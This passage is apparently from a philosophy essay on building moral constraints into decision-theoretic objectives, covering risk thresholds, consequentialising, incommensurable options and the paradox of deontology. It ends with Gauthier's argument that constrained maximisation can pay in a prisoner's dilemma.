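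David Enoch and two colleagues propose limiting the risk to each possible victim instead. Each skier faces only a 4 per cent risk of wrongful death, so you may shoot both. Huemer replies with the case of a soldier who can end a war in either of two ways, each of which would save many more lives than it took. He can shoot one man who has a 10.1 per cent chance of being an innocent civilian, or let a computer destroy one of ten cities at random, each with a million civilians. If the limit is 10 per cent per person, he must let the computer destroy a city. This seems a decisive objection to using the limit on its own, though one could combine it with a rule about numbers.

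Another approach keeps lexical priority but lets people ignore very small risks. Smith shows that which risks they may ignore then depends on how outcomes are counted. Suppose a pile of ten million pills contains ten poisoned pills and the rest are painkillers, and you may ignore any outcome with a probability below one in five million. If you hand a friend a pill at random, the chance that it is poisoned is one in a million, which is too high to ignore. But the chance of handing over any particular poisoned pill is only one in ten million, so if each poisoned pill counts as a separate outcome, you may ignore all ten. If each painkiller also counts separately, you may ignore every possible outcome, which leaves nothing to evaluate. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, also argues that ignoring even extremely remote possibilities makes it much harder to decide rationally.

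Smith's solution is to ignore outcomes because they are abnormal rather than because they are improbable. If a sober driver in a sound car killed someone on a short trip, that would need a special explanation, whereas picking a poisoned pill at random would not. So you may drive to the pharmacy, but you may not hand over a pill. This handles the pharmacy case well, but it also forbids handing over a pill when only one in a billion is poisoned, however many headaches the pills would cure. That is close to the result that made lexical priority hard to accept. Smith is also troubled that an outcome could be quite probable and still abnormal enough to ignore.

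A limit such as 5 per cent can also seem arbitrary. Tarsney derives one from a principle called stochastic dominance, which rejects an option if another is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some level. Suppose you have a ticket for a big match but may have promised to help a friend paint her house that afternoon. Assume that keeping a promise is better than anything you could do without a duty, that breaking one is worse than anything else, and that the match would be better than painting if you made no promise. Let $p$ be the probability that you promised. Painting is at least as good as going to the match with no promise broken only if you promised, so it has probability $p$ of being that good. Going to the match is that good only if you didn't promise, which has probability $1 - p$. Painting is also certain to avoid the worst outcome, so it dominates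 whenever $p \geq 1 - p$, that is, when $p$ is at least one half.

This gives a limit of 50 per cent without anyone having to say how bad it is to break a promise. But that limit is far too high for serious wrongs, since it would let a judge punish someone with a 49 per cent chance of being innocent. Tarsney treats it as a minimum requirement that stricter principles could supplement. The argument also relies on a kept promise being better than a free afternoon. If keeping a promise only avoids a wrong, painting does not dominate unless you are certain that you promised.

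Another of Tarsney's arguments makes it hard to allow any risk and remain an absolutist. Suppose you may run a 1 per cent risk of killing an innocent person in order to save ten others. Then a thousand people may each do so in separate cases, although someone innocent will almost certainly die. It seems that one person may also do it a thousand times over a lifetime, or all at once with a thousand buttons or a single master button. That differs little from using the master button when you know that exactly ten of the thousand targets are innocent, which in turn differs little from using it when you also know their names. You would then be killing ten people you knew to be innocent in order to save ten thousand.

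Tarsney thinks the least implausible place to stop is before the case with only a master button, where there is only one choice. Someone who cares about the risk to each person could accept every step but the last, because only at that step do you know that a particular person is innocent. Tarsney replies that permission to kill would then depend on not finding out who the victims were.

These problems arise whether the norm is part of the score or a separate filter on the options. A planner who first removes options that are too risky still has to decide what the risk limit applies to. Huemer concludes that every constraint should have a finite weight, multiplied by the probability of violating it, so that a large enough benefit can outweigh any constraint.

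The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proposal that keeps more of the constraint's force, while still using ordinary numbers, by putting a ceiling on the value of everything else. If saving lives can never be worth more than 100 and killing an innocent person is worth −1,000, it is never right to kill an innocent person for certain, but a risk of up to 10 per cent can be worth taking. Suppose that saving one group from the skiers is worth 45 and saving both is worth only 70, because the total has to level off. If each shot has an expected loss of 40, one shot scores 45 − 40 = 5 and two score 70 − 80 = −10, so you may save either group but not both. This is consistent with expected utility theory, but it treats the second ten people as worth less because you have already saved ten others.

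### Consequentialising

These repairs try to write a single constraint into the objective, and many philosophers have tried to do the same with whole moral theories. To consequentialise a theory is to restate it as an instruction to bring about the best outcome, with "best" defined to fit the theory's verdicts. Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, quotes James Dreier's recipe, which is to take the features of an act that the theory treats as relevant and "build them into the consequences". If a theory forbids breaking promises, an outcome in which someone has broken one counts as worse for that reason.

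The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* explains the appeal of writing a norm into the objective. Many people are drawn to the idea that an act is right if no alternative has a better outcome, but they cannot accept that it is right to maim an innocent person for slightly more pleasure overall. A richer account of good outcomes might let them keep the idea and avoid that conclusion.

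An objective that captures the norm of keeping promises has to do more than count broken promises. Suppose Abe can stop Bert and Carl from breaking their promises only by breaking one of his own. Two broken promises are worse than one, yet most people think Abe should keep his, though whether that is rational is disputed. Consequentialisers usually reply that Abe has a special responsibility for his own promises, and so should rank the outcomes differently from a bystander. Douglas Portmore uses two rankings. One counts only other people's welfare, while the other counts everyone's but gives the agent's own ten times the usual weight. An act is permissible unless some alternative ranks higher on both. You may therefore take two painkillers yourself, even if they could relieve two strangers, and you may also give them away.

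Brown proves that some theories cannot be restated in this way, if consequentialism means that there is exactly one complete ranking of outcomes and that the right options are always those at the top of it. A theory fits that description if and only if it meets three conditions:

- **Agent neutrality.** Which outcomes are right to choose does not depend on who is choosing.
- **No moral dilemmas.** There is always at least one right option.
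- **Dominance.** If A is right and B is wrong in one choice, B is wrong in every choice that includes A.

The main step in the proof is to build the ranking from choices between two options. B counts as at least as good as A if it is right to choose B when only A and B are available. Since there are no dilemmas, this compares every pair. We must still show that the ranking is transitive. Suppose B is right against A and C is right against B, but C is wrong against A. When all three are available, C is wrong by dominance, because A is there. If B were right, dominance would make C wrong against B alone, contradicting our assumption, so B is also wrong. A is wrong too, since otherwise dominance would make B wrong against A alone. No option is then right, which contradicts the assumption that there are no dilemmas.

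A theory on which Abe must keep his own promise violates agent neutrality. Brown thinks that giving each agent a separate ranking does not help, because nothing determines how Abe's outcomes compare with Carl's, so there is no single thing that everyone ought to maximise. Howard argues instead, in *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View*, that constraints of this kind are consistent with value that is the same for everyone. The disagreement matters less if the question is whether one agent's objective can include a norm, because Abe's objective needs to rank only Abe's options.

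The other two conditions do apply to a single agent. Suppose a planner has promised the hospital's one bed to two patients for the same night. Some philosophers would say every option open to the planner is wrong. No ranking of a finite set of options can give that verdict, because some option always comes top. Brown counts this in favour of consequentialism, since he doubts that such dilemmas exist.

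Dominance excludes theories that require only a good enough option. One such theory says that an option is right if it produces at least 80 per cent as much welfare as the best one available. If the options produce 100, 80 and 120 units of welfare, the threshold is 96, so 100 is right and 80 is wrong. If 60 replaces 120, the threshold falls to 80, so 80 becomes right even though 100 is still available. No fixed ranking of outcomes gives both results.

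### The last apple

Ordinary politeness can have the same effect. In an example of Amartya Sen's, a diner leaves the last apple in the bowl because it would be rude to take it, but would have taken that same apple if there had been another one as well. The diner's choices are reasonable, but they violate an assumption of expected utility theory. The theory normally assumes that if you may choose an option from a larger set, you may also choose it from a smaller set that contains it.

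Describing the options more fully can restore consistency, because "taking the last apple" and "taking one of two apples" then count as different options. If an apple is worth 5 and taking the last one carries a penalty of 8, the diner scores −3 for taking the last apple, 0 for taking nothing and 5 for taking one of two. A maximiser with these scores behaves just like the diner, at least as long as no apple is worth more than 8.

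Redescribing the option this way seems reasonable, since being the last apple is a real feature that matters to the diner. But if options may always be redescribed, no pattern of choices counts as inconsistent. Someone who prefers tea to coffee on one menu and coffee to tea on another can say that tea beside cake is a different thing from tea beside toast. Ruling this out requires a view about which differences matter, and in the diner's case that view comes from the norm of politeness. The modeller must already know the norm to know that "last" belongs in the description. Brown objects to making the value of an outcome depend on the set of alternatives for the same reason he objects to making it depend on the agent, which is that many rankings would then fit the choices equally well and nothing would single out one of them as the good.

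Norms about risk may need redescription too. Suppose a driver speeds past a school and happens to hit nobody. The children end up as they would have if the driver had been careful, but many people would say that the driver wronged them by endangering them. In standard expected utility theory, an outcome's utility does not depend on how probable it was or on what else could have happened. To include the wrong, one has to list "unharmed, but only by luck" as a separate outcome, which makes the risk part of the outcome as well as the probabilities.

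### Options that cannot be ranked

So far, for any two options, either one has been better or they have been equally good. Some options may not be comparable in this way. Suppose Dana is choosing between a career in law and one in music and finds neither better. If they were exactly equal, a slightly higher salary in law would make law the better choice. Dana still finds neither better when the salary is raised, so the two careers seem not to be equal either. Philosophers call the values in such a choice incommensurable. The raise would probably still make no difference after another year's thought, so the explanation is probably not that Dana hasn't thought hard enough.

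Sen distinguishes two things people may mean by the best option. An option is optimal if it is at least as good as every other, and maximal if no other is better. In a complete ranking these are the same, but for Dana, law and music are both maximal and neither is optimal. Sen illustrates the difference with the old story of a donkey that starves between two haystacks because it cannot decide which is better. If the donkey cannot rank the haystacks, neither is optimal, but both are maximal and much better than starving.

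Asking people to choose a maximal option therefore seems enough. Brown supports this with the example of a promise to show a visitor one of the most impressive sights in Britain. If the visitor sees Salisbury Cathedral, and it cannot be ranked against Stonehenge, the visitor has no grounds for complaint, because nothing in Britain is more impressive than the cathedral.

No single score can represent such a ranking, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. Brown's example involves two people whose welfare is assumed to be incomparable. The possible outcomes are (2, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0), where the numbers are the first and second person's welfare. If all three are available, (0, 1) is right but (1, 0) is wrong, because (2, 0) is better for the first person and no worse for the second. If only (0, 1) and (1, 0) are available, both are right. Together, these verdicts violate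 dominance. Counting a point of welfare equally for both people would give a single score, but it would add the comparison that was missing.

Choosing maximal options can leave an agent worse off. Dana might give up the better-paid law job for music, since music is not worse, and later give up music for a law job at the old salary, since that is not worse than music. Each move is permissible, but Dana ends up with less money for the same work. Dana can avoid this by refusing anything worse than an option already given up. The choice then depends on Dana's past choices as well as on how the remaining options compare.

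When several options are maximal, something other than the ranking has to settle the choice. This could be a whim, a coin toss, or a norm. For example, a hospital that cannot rank two patients' claims might follow the norm of treating whoever came first. The norm guides the decision without changing how good either option is.

### The same verdicts for different reasons

Even if none of these difficulties arises and a norm and an objective agree in every possible case, the objective may still be only a copy of the norm. Brown compares consequentialising to a builder who is hired to paint your red house blue but instead builds a perfect blue copy next door, leaving your house red. Brown avoids this problem by letting consequentialists define "the good" as whatever ought to be maximised, and by treating consequentialism as an account only of which acts are right, not of why they are right.

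Two theories can forbid the same acts for completely different reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a theory on which lying is wrong because God wills that people keep the Ten Commandments. Its consequentialist counterpart ranks every outcome in which the agent breaks a commandment below every outcome in which the agent breaks none, so it forbids the same acts. But on the counterpart, lying is wrong because a better outcome was available, not because of God's will.

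In the hospital, too, one planner might keep all ten patients because the hospital owes them treatment, while another keeps them because its score includes a huge penalty for dropping anyone. If a patient stops wanting her bed, the first planner no longer has that reason to keep her, but the second is still penalised for removing her until somebody adds an exception. Someone may then have to add another exception for a patient who was confused when she gave up her place, and a penalty for not apologising to a patient dropped by mistake. With enough additions the two planners may always make the same decisions, but whoever makes the additions has to work out each time what the hospital owes its patients.

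Some consequentialisers would reject this account of which theory copies the other. They think the ranking explains why acts are right or wrong, and that Abe should keep his promise because breaking it is worse from his position. That could be true, and the fact that two theories agree about every case neither refutes nor supports it. But when asked why the outcome is worse from Abe's position, they appeal to his special responsibility for his own promises, and someone who never thought in terms of outcomes could give the same reason for keeping the promise.

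## The objection that moral constraints are irrational

Abe may not break one promise even to stop Bert and Carl from breaking theirs. Such a constraint is more puzzling when lives are at stake. Suppose five gunmen are each about to murder a different person, and you can stop them only by killing someone else, who threatens nobody. Most people think you must not kill that person. But if murder is so terrible, it is hard to see why morality should forbid a murder that would prevent five others.

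Philosophers usually call theories with such prohibitions deontological, from the Greek for duty (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Deontological Ethics*), and they call the puzzle the paradox of deontology.

### Scheffler's argument

Scheffler (1985), in *Agent-Centred Restrictions, Rationality, and the Virtues*, gives the puzzle its best-known form. He considers restrictions that it is wrong to violate even when one violation would minimise the total number of violations and make no other moral difference. His case against them runs roughly as follows:

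1. It is morally preferable that nobody violates the restriction than that anybody does.
2. If a goal is desirable, and one option is certain to achieve it better than another, it is rational, other things being equal, to choose that option.
3. Sometimes one violation would prevent several equally serious ones and make no other moral difference.
4. In such a case, it is rational to commit the one violation.
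5. The restriction forbids this, so it seems irrational.

Scheffler calls the principle about goals "maximizing rationality". People do not have to be consequentialists to accept it, since they rely on it whenever they choose the quicker train or the more effective drug. Defenders of the restriction also cannot easily deny that violations are bad. If murder did not matter from any point of view wider than your own, it would be hard to explain why you should not commit one that benefits you. Egoists avoid the paradox because they do not claim it is desirable that everyone gets what they want. An egoist can therefore thwart five other egoists without frustrating any goal that egoism treats as desirable.

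Scheffler leaves open whether the restrictions can be defended. He thinks a defender must either reconcile them with maximising or show that practical reason includes something besides maximising. It isn't enough to say that the restrictions seem natural, because maximising seems natural too.

The argument starts from the claim that no murders are better than some, but it also needs the claim that one murder is better than five. Several of the replies deny this second claim, obvious as it sounds, when the one murder is a means of preventing the five.

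### Goals and side constraints

Robert Nozick himself raised the puzzle in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). One way to take rights seriously is to minimise violations of them. Nozick called this a "utilitarianism of rights", according to a University at Buffalo course module. This view would allow a sheriff to have an innocent man killed if that would calm a mob about to kill several people.

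Nozick instead treats rights as side constraints, which limit what you may do in pursuit of any goal, including the goal of reducing rights violations. According to course notes from Pomona College, the sheriff then faces no dilemma. He must not kill the innocent man, and he is permitted but not required to save the mob's victims if he can do so without violating anyone's rights.

Nozick's distinction shows why a constraint cannot simply be a heavy weight on killing. Suppose a theorist treats each murder as being as bad as a thousand accidental deaths. If the mob would murder five people, its murders count as 5,000 deaths and the sheriff's one murder counts as 1,000, so the sheriff should still commit the murder. Raising the weight doesn't help, because five murders will always count for more than one. The theorist would have to give extra weight to the sheriff's own murders, as in the rankings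 that differ from one agent to another.

Nozick defends side constraints by appealing to the separateness of persons. As Essential Scholars (2022) quote him, using someone for other people's ends fails to respect the fact "that his is the only life he has". This is a good reply to the claim that a benefit to five people compensates the person who dies for them. But each of the five is also a separate person with only one life. Nozick has shown that his view is not a failed attempt to minimise violations, but he still has to explain why respect for separate persons takes the form of a constraint.

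### A different aim for each agent

Perhaps morality gives you only the aim of not murdering anyone yourself, rather than the aim of reducing murders. You achieve that by refusing to kill the sixth person, whatever the gunmen do. Dougherty calls this kind of account the Textbook View, and describes it as "agent-relative" because each agent has a special concern with his or her own killings. You would then be in the same position as the egoist, and your refusal would not frustrate any shared goal.

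Scheffler objects that your aim of not committing murder seems to depend on the shared aim that there be fewer murders. Part of the reason you should not murder people is that murder is objectionable whoever does it. If so, it is odd to give priority to not committing murder yourself when this leads to more murders.

The reply is also hard to defend when one person is responsible for all the killings. Suppose a man poisoned five people last night and now regrets it. He could save them, but only by killing a sixth person to make the antidote. He would then have killed one person instead of five, so he should make the antidote if his aim is to kill as few people as possible. Yet he seems to have no more right to kill the sixth person than a passing stranger would.

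Even if we describe his aim as not killing anyone *now*, it is unclear why a murder today should matter more to him than five he began yesterday, unless the explanation concerns the person he would be killing rather than his own record.

The case changes if the other murders are still in the future. If someone expects to kill five people next week but could decide not to, he should decide not to, and then he has no need to kill anyone today. It is harder to say what he should do if he knows he won't make that decision, much as Professor Procrastinate could write the review but won't. *A Diachronic Consistency Argument for Minimizing One’s Own Rights Violations* reports that deontologists disagree about such cases. It argues that people have a duty to violate rights now if that is the only way to keep themselves from violating more rights later, provided the later violations are at least as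 serious. The argument rests on widely accepted requirements of consistency in choice. A deontologist who accepts it can still refuse to kill one person to stop the five gunmen, but can no longer say that nobody may ever violate a right to minimise violations.

### The status of persons

Frances Kamm bases her explanation on the victims' status. In the second volume of *Morality, Mortality*, she argues that people have a high degree of inviolability, meaning that there are strict limits on what others may do to them. If you were permitted to kill the sixth person to save the five, everybody would have a lower status, including the five, because others would be permitted to kill any of them to save a larger number.

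The gunmen do not take this status away, because murdering people does not make it permissible to murder them. Inviolability therefore depends on what is permissible, not on how many murders happen. Killing someone could not produce more of it, so there is nothing here to maximise. The account also covers the poisoner, because the sixth person's status does not depend on who poisoned the others. Bruns (2021) divides the paradox into a puzzle about rationality and a puzzle about value, and likewise answers by appealing to people's moral standing.

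Shelly Kagan objected that inviolability is only one aspect of a person's status. If you may kill one person to save five, people are less inviolable but more "saveable", because others may do more to rescue them. Kamm has to show that being inviolable matters more, and someone the gunmen are about to kill might disagree.

Showing that it would be good for people to be inviolable also doesn't show that they are. *On Defending Deontology* (1998) attributes to Kamm, Warren Quinn and Thomas Nagel the argument that a world in which people have deontological reasons is a better world. It might also be better if everyone's life had a cosmic purpose, but that is no evidence that it does. Kamm can avoid this objection by treating inviolability as part of what a person is owed rather than as a benefit, but she would then need another argument that people are owed it.

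### Foot on the best outcome

Philippa Foot doubts that we understand the complaint that a constraint makes us choose a worse outcome. In "Utilitarianism and the Virtues" (1983; second version 1985), she accepts that people sometimes compare outcomes. If you can rescue only one of two groups, benevolence requires you to save the larger. But benevolence is only one virtue, and justice limits what we may do out of benevolence. Foot thinks that when justice forbids an act, we can no longer ask whether the outcome that includes the act would be better, because "better outcome" gets its moral meaning from the virtues and has no use in such a case.

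Scheffler has three replies. First, non-consequentialists often describe a dilemma by saying that violating someone's rights would produce better results, and they seem to know what they mean. Second, one can state the paradox without mentioning outcomes, by counting murders and asking why it is wrong to reduce the number. Third, if the consequentialist's question made no sense, it would be mysterious that Foot herself finds consequentialism so hard to dismiss.

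The reply about counting is the most damaging, but Foot has an answer to it. In the 1983 version, she says that a benevolent person does not wish for a killing that minimises killings, "either by his own agency or that of anyone else". She can therefore agree that no murders would be best and deny that one murder to prevent five is second best, but she needs a reason for the denial. Scheffler considers the suggestion that virtues matter because they make the virtuous person's own life go well. That would remove the paradox, but it misidentifies what is wrong with murder, which surely has more to do with the victim. Scheffler also isn't sure that Foot would accept the suggestion.

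### What one person may do to another

Cummiskey (2011) explains in *Korsgaard's Rejection of Consequentialism* that Korsgaard, a Kantian, blames the paradox on a "production" view of action, on which the function of an action is to bring something about. If that were right, it would be natural to judge actions by their results, and constraints would need special justification. Korsgaard thinks that an action consists of an act together with its purpose, and that it is justified when there is good reason to do that act for that purpose. If "killing her in order to save them" fails this test, it is wrong, however many similar actions it would prevent.

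Cummiskey replies that a consequentialist could accept all of this. Korsgaard requires people to act on principles that everyone could adopt. If everyone adopted the principle of promoting the good, there would be more good, so the principle does not defeat itself. Kant thought that strict duties, such as the duty not to murder, limit how far we may go in promoting other people's happiness, but Cummiskey says a Kantian has to prove this. Korsgaard's account therefore removes a presumption against constraints, but it may not establish any on its own.

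In *Constraints, you, and your victims*, Steuwer (2023) emphasises the relation between an agent and the people the agent might harm. One way to develop this idea is to consider whom you would wrong. If you refuse to kill the sixth person, the gunmen wrong the five, but you wrong nobody. If you kill her, you wrong her, and she can object to what you in particular have done. This seems to explain why people recoil from killing her better than a concern for clean hands does. The explanation is harder to apply to the poisoner, since all six people could object to him.

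*The Best Argument Against Deontology Is About Suitcases*, a post from May 2026, uses a puzzle from a paper by Kacper Kowalczyk to test whether a constraint protects the people it is meant to protect. A train is about to kill two people, and you can stop it by pushing a third off a bridge. All three are inside suitcases, and nobody knows who is where. If each person is equally likely to be on the bridge, pushing raises everyone's chance of survival from one in three to two in three, so each has reason to want you to push.

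But suppose you open the suitcase on the bridge and find Anna. The constraint now forbids you to push her, and it would have forbidden pushing whichever of the three you had found. A deontologist who allows the push while the suitcases are closed must accept that looking inside would make it wrong, even though you already knew you would find one of the three. This resembles Tarsney's complaint that permission to kill should not depend on remaining ignorant of who the victims are. A deontologist who forbids the push whether the suitcases are open or closed is consistent, but goes against what was in everyone's interest when you had to choose. The post's claim that no plausible reply exists seems too strong, because a deontologist can say that Anna never agreed to the gamble, and that her earlier chance of surviving does not entitle anyone to push her. This reply is much weaker if all three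 would have agreed.

### Excluding a reason

Raz's earlier book *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975) suggests a way to describe how a constraint affects opposing reasons. It introduces exclusionary reasons, which are reasons not to act on certain other reasons. His example is Ann, who must accept or refuse an investment by midnight. She refuses because she is too tired to trust her judgement, though she does not think the investment is bad. Her tiredness is a reason not to act on her opinion of it at all.

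Excluding a reason is different from giving the opposing reasons more weight, even infinitely more. Suppose an examiner finds the cases for passing and failing an essay exactly balanced on merit, and knows that the student will lose a scholarship if she fails. If the examiner counts the student's need but gives merit a million times more weight, the need breaks the tie and the student passes. The same happens if merit has lexical priority over need. But if the rules of marking exclude need, it cannot break even a tie, and the examiner has to decide some other way, perhaps by asking a colleague to read the essay.

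Exclusions also have a scope. The same examiner may count the student's need when deciding whether to lend her money.

Raz thinks a binding norm combines an ordinary reason to do what it requires with an exclusionary reason not to act on certain reasons against doing it. On this model, you have a reason not to kill the sixth person and a second reason not to kill her to save the other five. This second reason would apply equally if killing her would save fifty. The danger to the five is still an excellent reason to call the police or shout a warning.

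A critic could reproduce these choices by giving the five lives zero weight whenever you are deciding whether to kill, but the critic would have to consult the exclusion first.

If constraints exclude reasons, a defender can reject the principle that it is always rational to choose the option that better achieves a desirable goal, because a goal can be desirable even when you should not act on it. But the model does not explain why anyone should exclude saving the five as a reason to act. Ann has a good reason to exclude some considerations, since she would probably judge badly, but that reason does not apply to someone who is certain that killing one person would save five. For that case, the defender still needs something like Kamm's account of status or the Kantian account of what people may do to each other.

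### What a bystander should hope for

Recent work has turned to what other people should want you to do. In "Must Consequentialists Kill?" (2018), Kieran Setiya argues that when you should not harm one person to benefit others, "you should not want others to do so either". A decent onlooker would not hope that you kill one person to save five others. Dougherty had already suggested that one could state the constraint as an aim everybody shares, namely that no one kills to prevent more killings by others.

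*Drawing the Consequentialism / Deontology Distinction* (2017), a post by the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, quotes Setiya's definition of consequentialism, on which you should choose an action whose consequences you should prefer, and what you should prefer does not depend on who you are. On this definition, a consequentialist can refuse to kill the sixth person, because five murders are preferable to one murder that prevents them. Chappell thinks the definition is both too strong and too weak. Portmore, in *Consequentializing Constraints*, thinks views like Setiya's and Dougherty's go wrong when one agent is responsible for all the violations. Dougherty's wording, for example, mentions only killings by others, so it does not apply to the poisoner.

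Chappell agrees with Setiya about what deontologists should want, but argues in *The Cost of Constraints* (2021) that it leads them into a contradiction. The journal *Free & Equal* (2025) has since published a version of the argument as "Preference and Prevention". It compares four outcomes:

| Outcome | What happens |
|---|---|
| Five Killings | You do nothing, and the gunmen murder five people |
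| One Killing to Prevent Five | You kill the sixth person, and the five survive |
| Failed Prevention | You kill the sixth person to save the five, but the gunmen murder them anyway |
| Six Killings | You kill the sixth person for fun, and the gunmen murder the five |

The argument has four premises:

1. Five Killings is preferable to One Killing to Prevent Five, because everyone should prefer that you not act wrongly.
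2. One Killing to Prevent Five is *vastly* preferable to Failed Prevention, where "vastly" means by more than the difference that one extra murder usually makes.
3. Failed Prevention is no worse than Six Killings, since killing to save lives is no worse than killing for fun.
4. Five Killings is not vastly preferable to Six Killings, because they differ by one ordinary murder.

These cannot all be true if preferences are transitive. The two outcomes in which you try to save the five must both fall between Five Killings and Six Killings, so they must be closer together than Five Killings and Six Killings are, even though five people live in one and die in the other. Chappell concludes that a deontologist who accepts the first premise cannot care enough about whether the rescue works.

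Setiya defended the first premise by saying that once the five are under threat, "the damage has been done", and that killing someone else only makes matters worse. Chappell replies that this gives too little weight to whether the five then live or die. The reply is strong, because if you have already killed the sixth person, everyone should hope desperately that the killing saved the five.

A deontologist can escape the objection by rejecting the first premise and holding that you must not kill the sixth person, but onlookers may prefer that you do. In *Why Constraints are Agent Neutral* (2021), Chappell mocks this view with a bystander who shouts "Push!" at someone on a footbridge but, when invited to push, says he mustn't because it would be wrong. In *Deontologists Shouldn't Vote*, Chappell calls the position "quiet" deontology, because on this view nobody can want anyone else to follow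 it.

The shouting makes the view look less plausible than it is. One of Chappell's commenters points out that a bystander can prefer the lesser evil without cheering for it, and can be horrified by the five murderers rather than by the person who refuses to push. The commenter also imagines six people who each want to kill for fun, where the sixth murder would happen to prevent the other five. It seems right to prefer that only the sixth succeeds, though nobody thinks this makes the murder permissible. Chappell calls this an interesting puzzle and does not immediately see how to reconcile it with other deontological judgements.

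Another reply is that how much a wrong counts depends on the alternatives. Before you act, you could still refrain, so the wrong you would do to the sixth person counts heavily against killing her. Once she is dead, nobody can undo that wrong, and only the five lives are at stake. This fits how people react, but it means giving up a single ranking of the four outcomes, as with the diner who would take an apple when two are left but not when only one is.

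Consequentialists can keep both maximisation and a single ranking, but they must give up the judgement that killing the sixth person is wrong. They can soften this by saying that people do better if they are very reluctant to kill, but when the facts are certain and nothing else is at stake, they must still say that you ought to kill the sixth person. Many people are more confident that this is false than they are in any principle about rational choice.

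### Catastrophes

A constraint against killing is hardest to defend when refusing to kill one person would let a whole city die. Nozick left open whether side constraints still hold when violating one would avert a catastrophe. Rawling's *Deontology* describes a common compromise, a threshold constraint, which forbids a kind of act unless enough is at stake. For example, it could forbid killing one person to save five but permit it to save a thousand.

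This avoids the most alarming consequence of an absolute ban, but the original paradox remains when five lives are at stake, or 999. It also raises the question of why the thousandth life should make such a difference. The boundary could be vague, so that no single life is decisive, but it would need a justification just as much as a sharp one.

Some of the replies also make thresholds hard to explain. If killing an innocent person to save others fails Korsgaard's test, it should fail even when it would save a thousand lives, unless the number saved is part of the description of the purpose. Foot would have to explain why justice stops forbidding the act beyond the threshold, and why it then makes sense again to talk of better outcomes.

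A constraint that gives way at a threshold could still exclude reasons rather than merely outweigh them. Suppose the threshold is a thousand lives, and you could save 999 people and a great library by killing one person. If the constraint is a weight that a thousand lives would just balance, adding the library to the 999 lives might be enough to justify the killing. If the constraint excludes both the library and any number of lives below a thousand, the library makes no difference. But then the thousandth life brings the other 999 back into consideration all at once, which is hard to believe.

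Kamm's account fits thresholds more easily because inviolability can come in degrees. If others may kill someone to save a thousand people but not to save five, that person is less inviolable than someone they may never kill, and more inviolable than someone they may kill to save two.

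## Limits that serve an agent's own aims

The constraints discussed so far have mostly seemed to make outcomes worse. If you refuse to kill the sixth person, the other five die, and keeping every patient on the hospital's schedule lengthens the average wait. But some limits benefit the person who accepts them. Someone who sticks to a budget, or whom everybody trusts to keep agreements, may get more of what they want than someone who looks for the best option on every occasion. If all constraints worked this way, an optimiser could accept them without any appeal to morality.

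### Tied to the mast

In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He plugs his crew's ears with wax, has them tie him to the mast, and tells them to tighten the ropes if he asks to be freed. Jon Elster built a theory of self-binding on this story in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). Roughly, people bind themselves when they set up a process in the outside world that makes them more likely to act in a certain way later. A drinker does this by taking a drug that makes alcohol unpleasant, and a saver does it by choosing an account that charges for early withdrawals.

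A theory of optimisation can accommodate this kind of binding, because neither Ulysses nor the saver has to turn down the best option available at the time. Ulysses can sail past with his own ears plugged, listen untied and drown, or listen tied up and live, and he picks the best of these. Once he is tied up, he has nothing left to decide. The saver can still withdraw the money, but the charge makes it better to leave it alone.

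Suppose a dieter has resolved not to take second helpings and is sitting in front of the dish, with nobody watching and nothing to prevent another serving. The dieter can still keep to the limit by choice. This takes fewer resources than setting up an external constraint, and it is possible when no such constraint is available. However, the dieter may have to turn down the option that scores highest at that moment, and it is not obvious how doing so could serve the aim that the score measures.

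### When it pays to keep agreements

In *Morals by agreement* (1986), Gauthier tries to show that it can be rational to constrain the pursuit of one's own interests even if rationality means maximising utility. He starts from the prisoner's dilemma, where two people each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $u''$. If both defect, each gets the smaller amount $u'$. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 and the other gets 0. Each person gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, so two people who simply maximise will both defect and get $u'$, although both could have had $u''$.

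Gauthier compares two ways of approaching such situations. A straightforward maximiser always takes the option that pays most. A constrained maximiser cooperates with people she expects to cooperate too, and defects against everyone else. Let $r$ be the share of constrained maximisers in the population. When two of them meet, they recognise each other and cooperate with probability $p$, and otherwise both defect. When a constrained maximiser meets a straightforward one, she mistakes him for someone like herself, and he exploits her, with probability $q$. Their expected payoffs are then

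$$\text{constrained: } u' + rp(u'' - u') - (1 - r)qu'$$

$$\text{straightforward: } u' + rq(1 - u')$$

Both start from $u'$, the payoff when nobody cooperates. The constrained maximiser gains $u'' - u'$ when she cooperates with someone like herself and loses $u'$ when a defector exploits her. The straightforward maximiser gains $1 - u'$ whenever he exploits someone. Setting the first payoff above the second and rearranging gives Gauthier's condition for constraint to pay:

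$$\frac{p}{q} > \frac{1 - u'}{u'' - u'} + \frac{(1 - r)u'}{r(u'' - u')}$$

The first term on the right compares what a successful cheat gains with what two cooperators gain. The second reflects the risk of meeting a cheat, which grows as constrained maximisers become rarer.

If $u'' = 2/3$, $u' = 1/3$ and half the population is constrained, the right-hand side is 2 + 1 = 3, so recognition has to be more than three times as likely as exploitation. With $p = 0.8$ and $q = 0.2$, the constrained maximiser expects about 0.43 and the straightforward one 0.40. If $q$ rises to 0.3, they expect about 0.42 and 0.43, so the straightforward maximiser does better. The required ratio rises to 11 if only a tenth of the population is constrained, and to 101 if only a hundredth is.

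### Looking constrained

The constrained maximiser does better because of how other people treat her, and they can respond only to what they notice. Someone who seemed just as reliable but cheated whenever cheating was to her advantage would get 1 where the constrained maximiser gets 2/3. So it seems a self-interested person should want a reputation for reliability without the constraint.

Gauthier's answer is that people are "translucent": others can judge their dispositions imperfectly, but better than by guessing. Capraro and Halpern (2016) use a similar idea to explain why people cooperate in experiments. They note that deception goes with bodily signs such as wider pupils, and that poker players watch for these "tells". A simple calculation shows roughly how translucent people have to be. Suppose two people expect to cooperate, but one decides to defect, and the other notices with probability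 $\alpha$ and defects too. Defecting then has an expected payoff of $\alpha u' + (1 - \alpha)$, where $u'$ is the payoff when both defect. With Gauthier's figures, this is less than the 2/3 from cooperating only if $\alpha$ is more than one half.

A close friend might well spot a liar more than half the time, but a stranger online probably would not. Gauthier's argument seems to give an accomplished liar a reason to lie more. Gauthier can reply that honest people have a reason to get better at spotting liars, but nothing guarantees that they will succeed.

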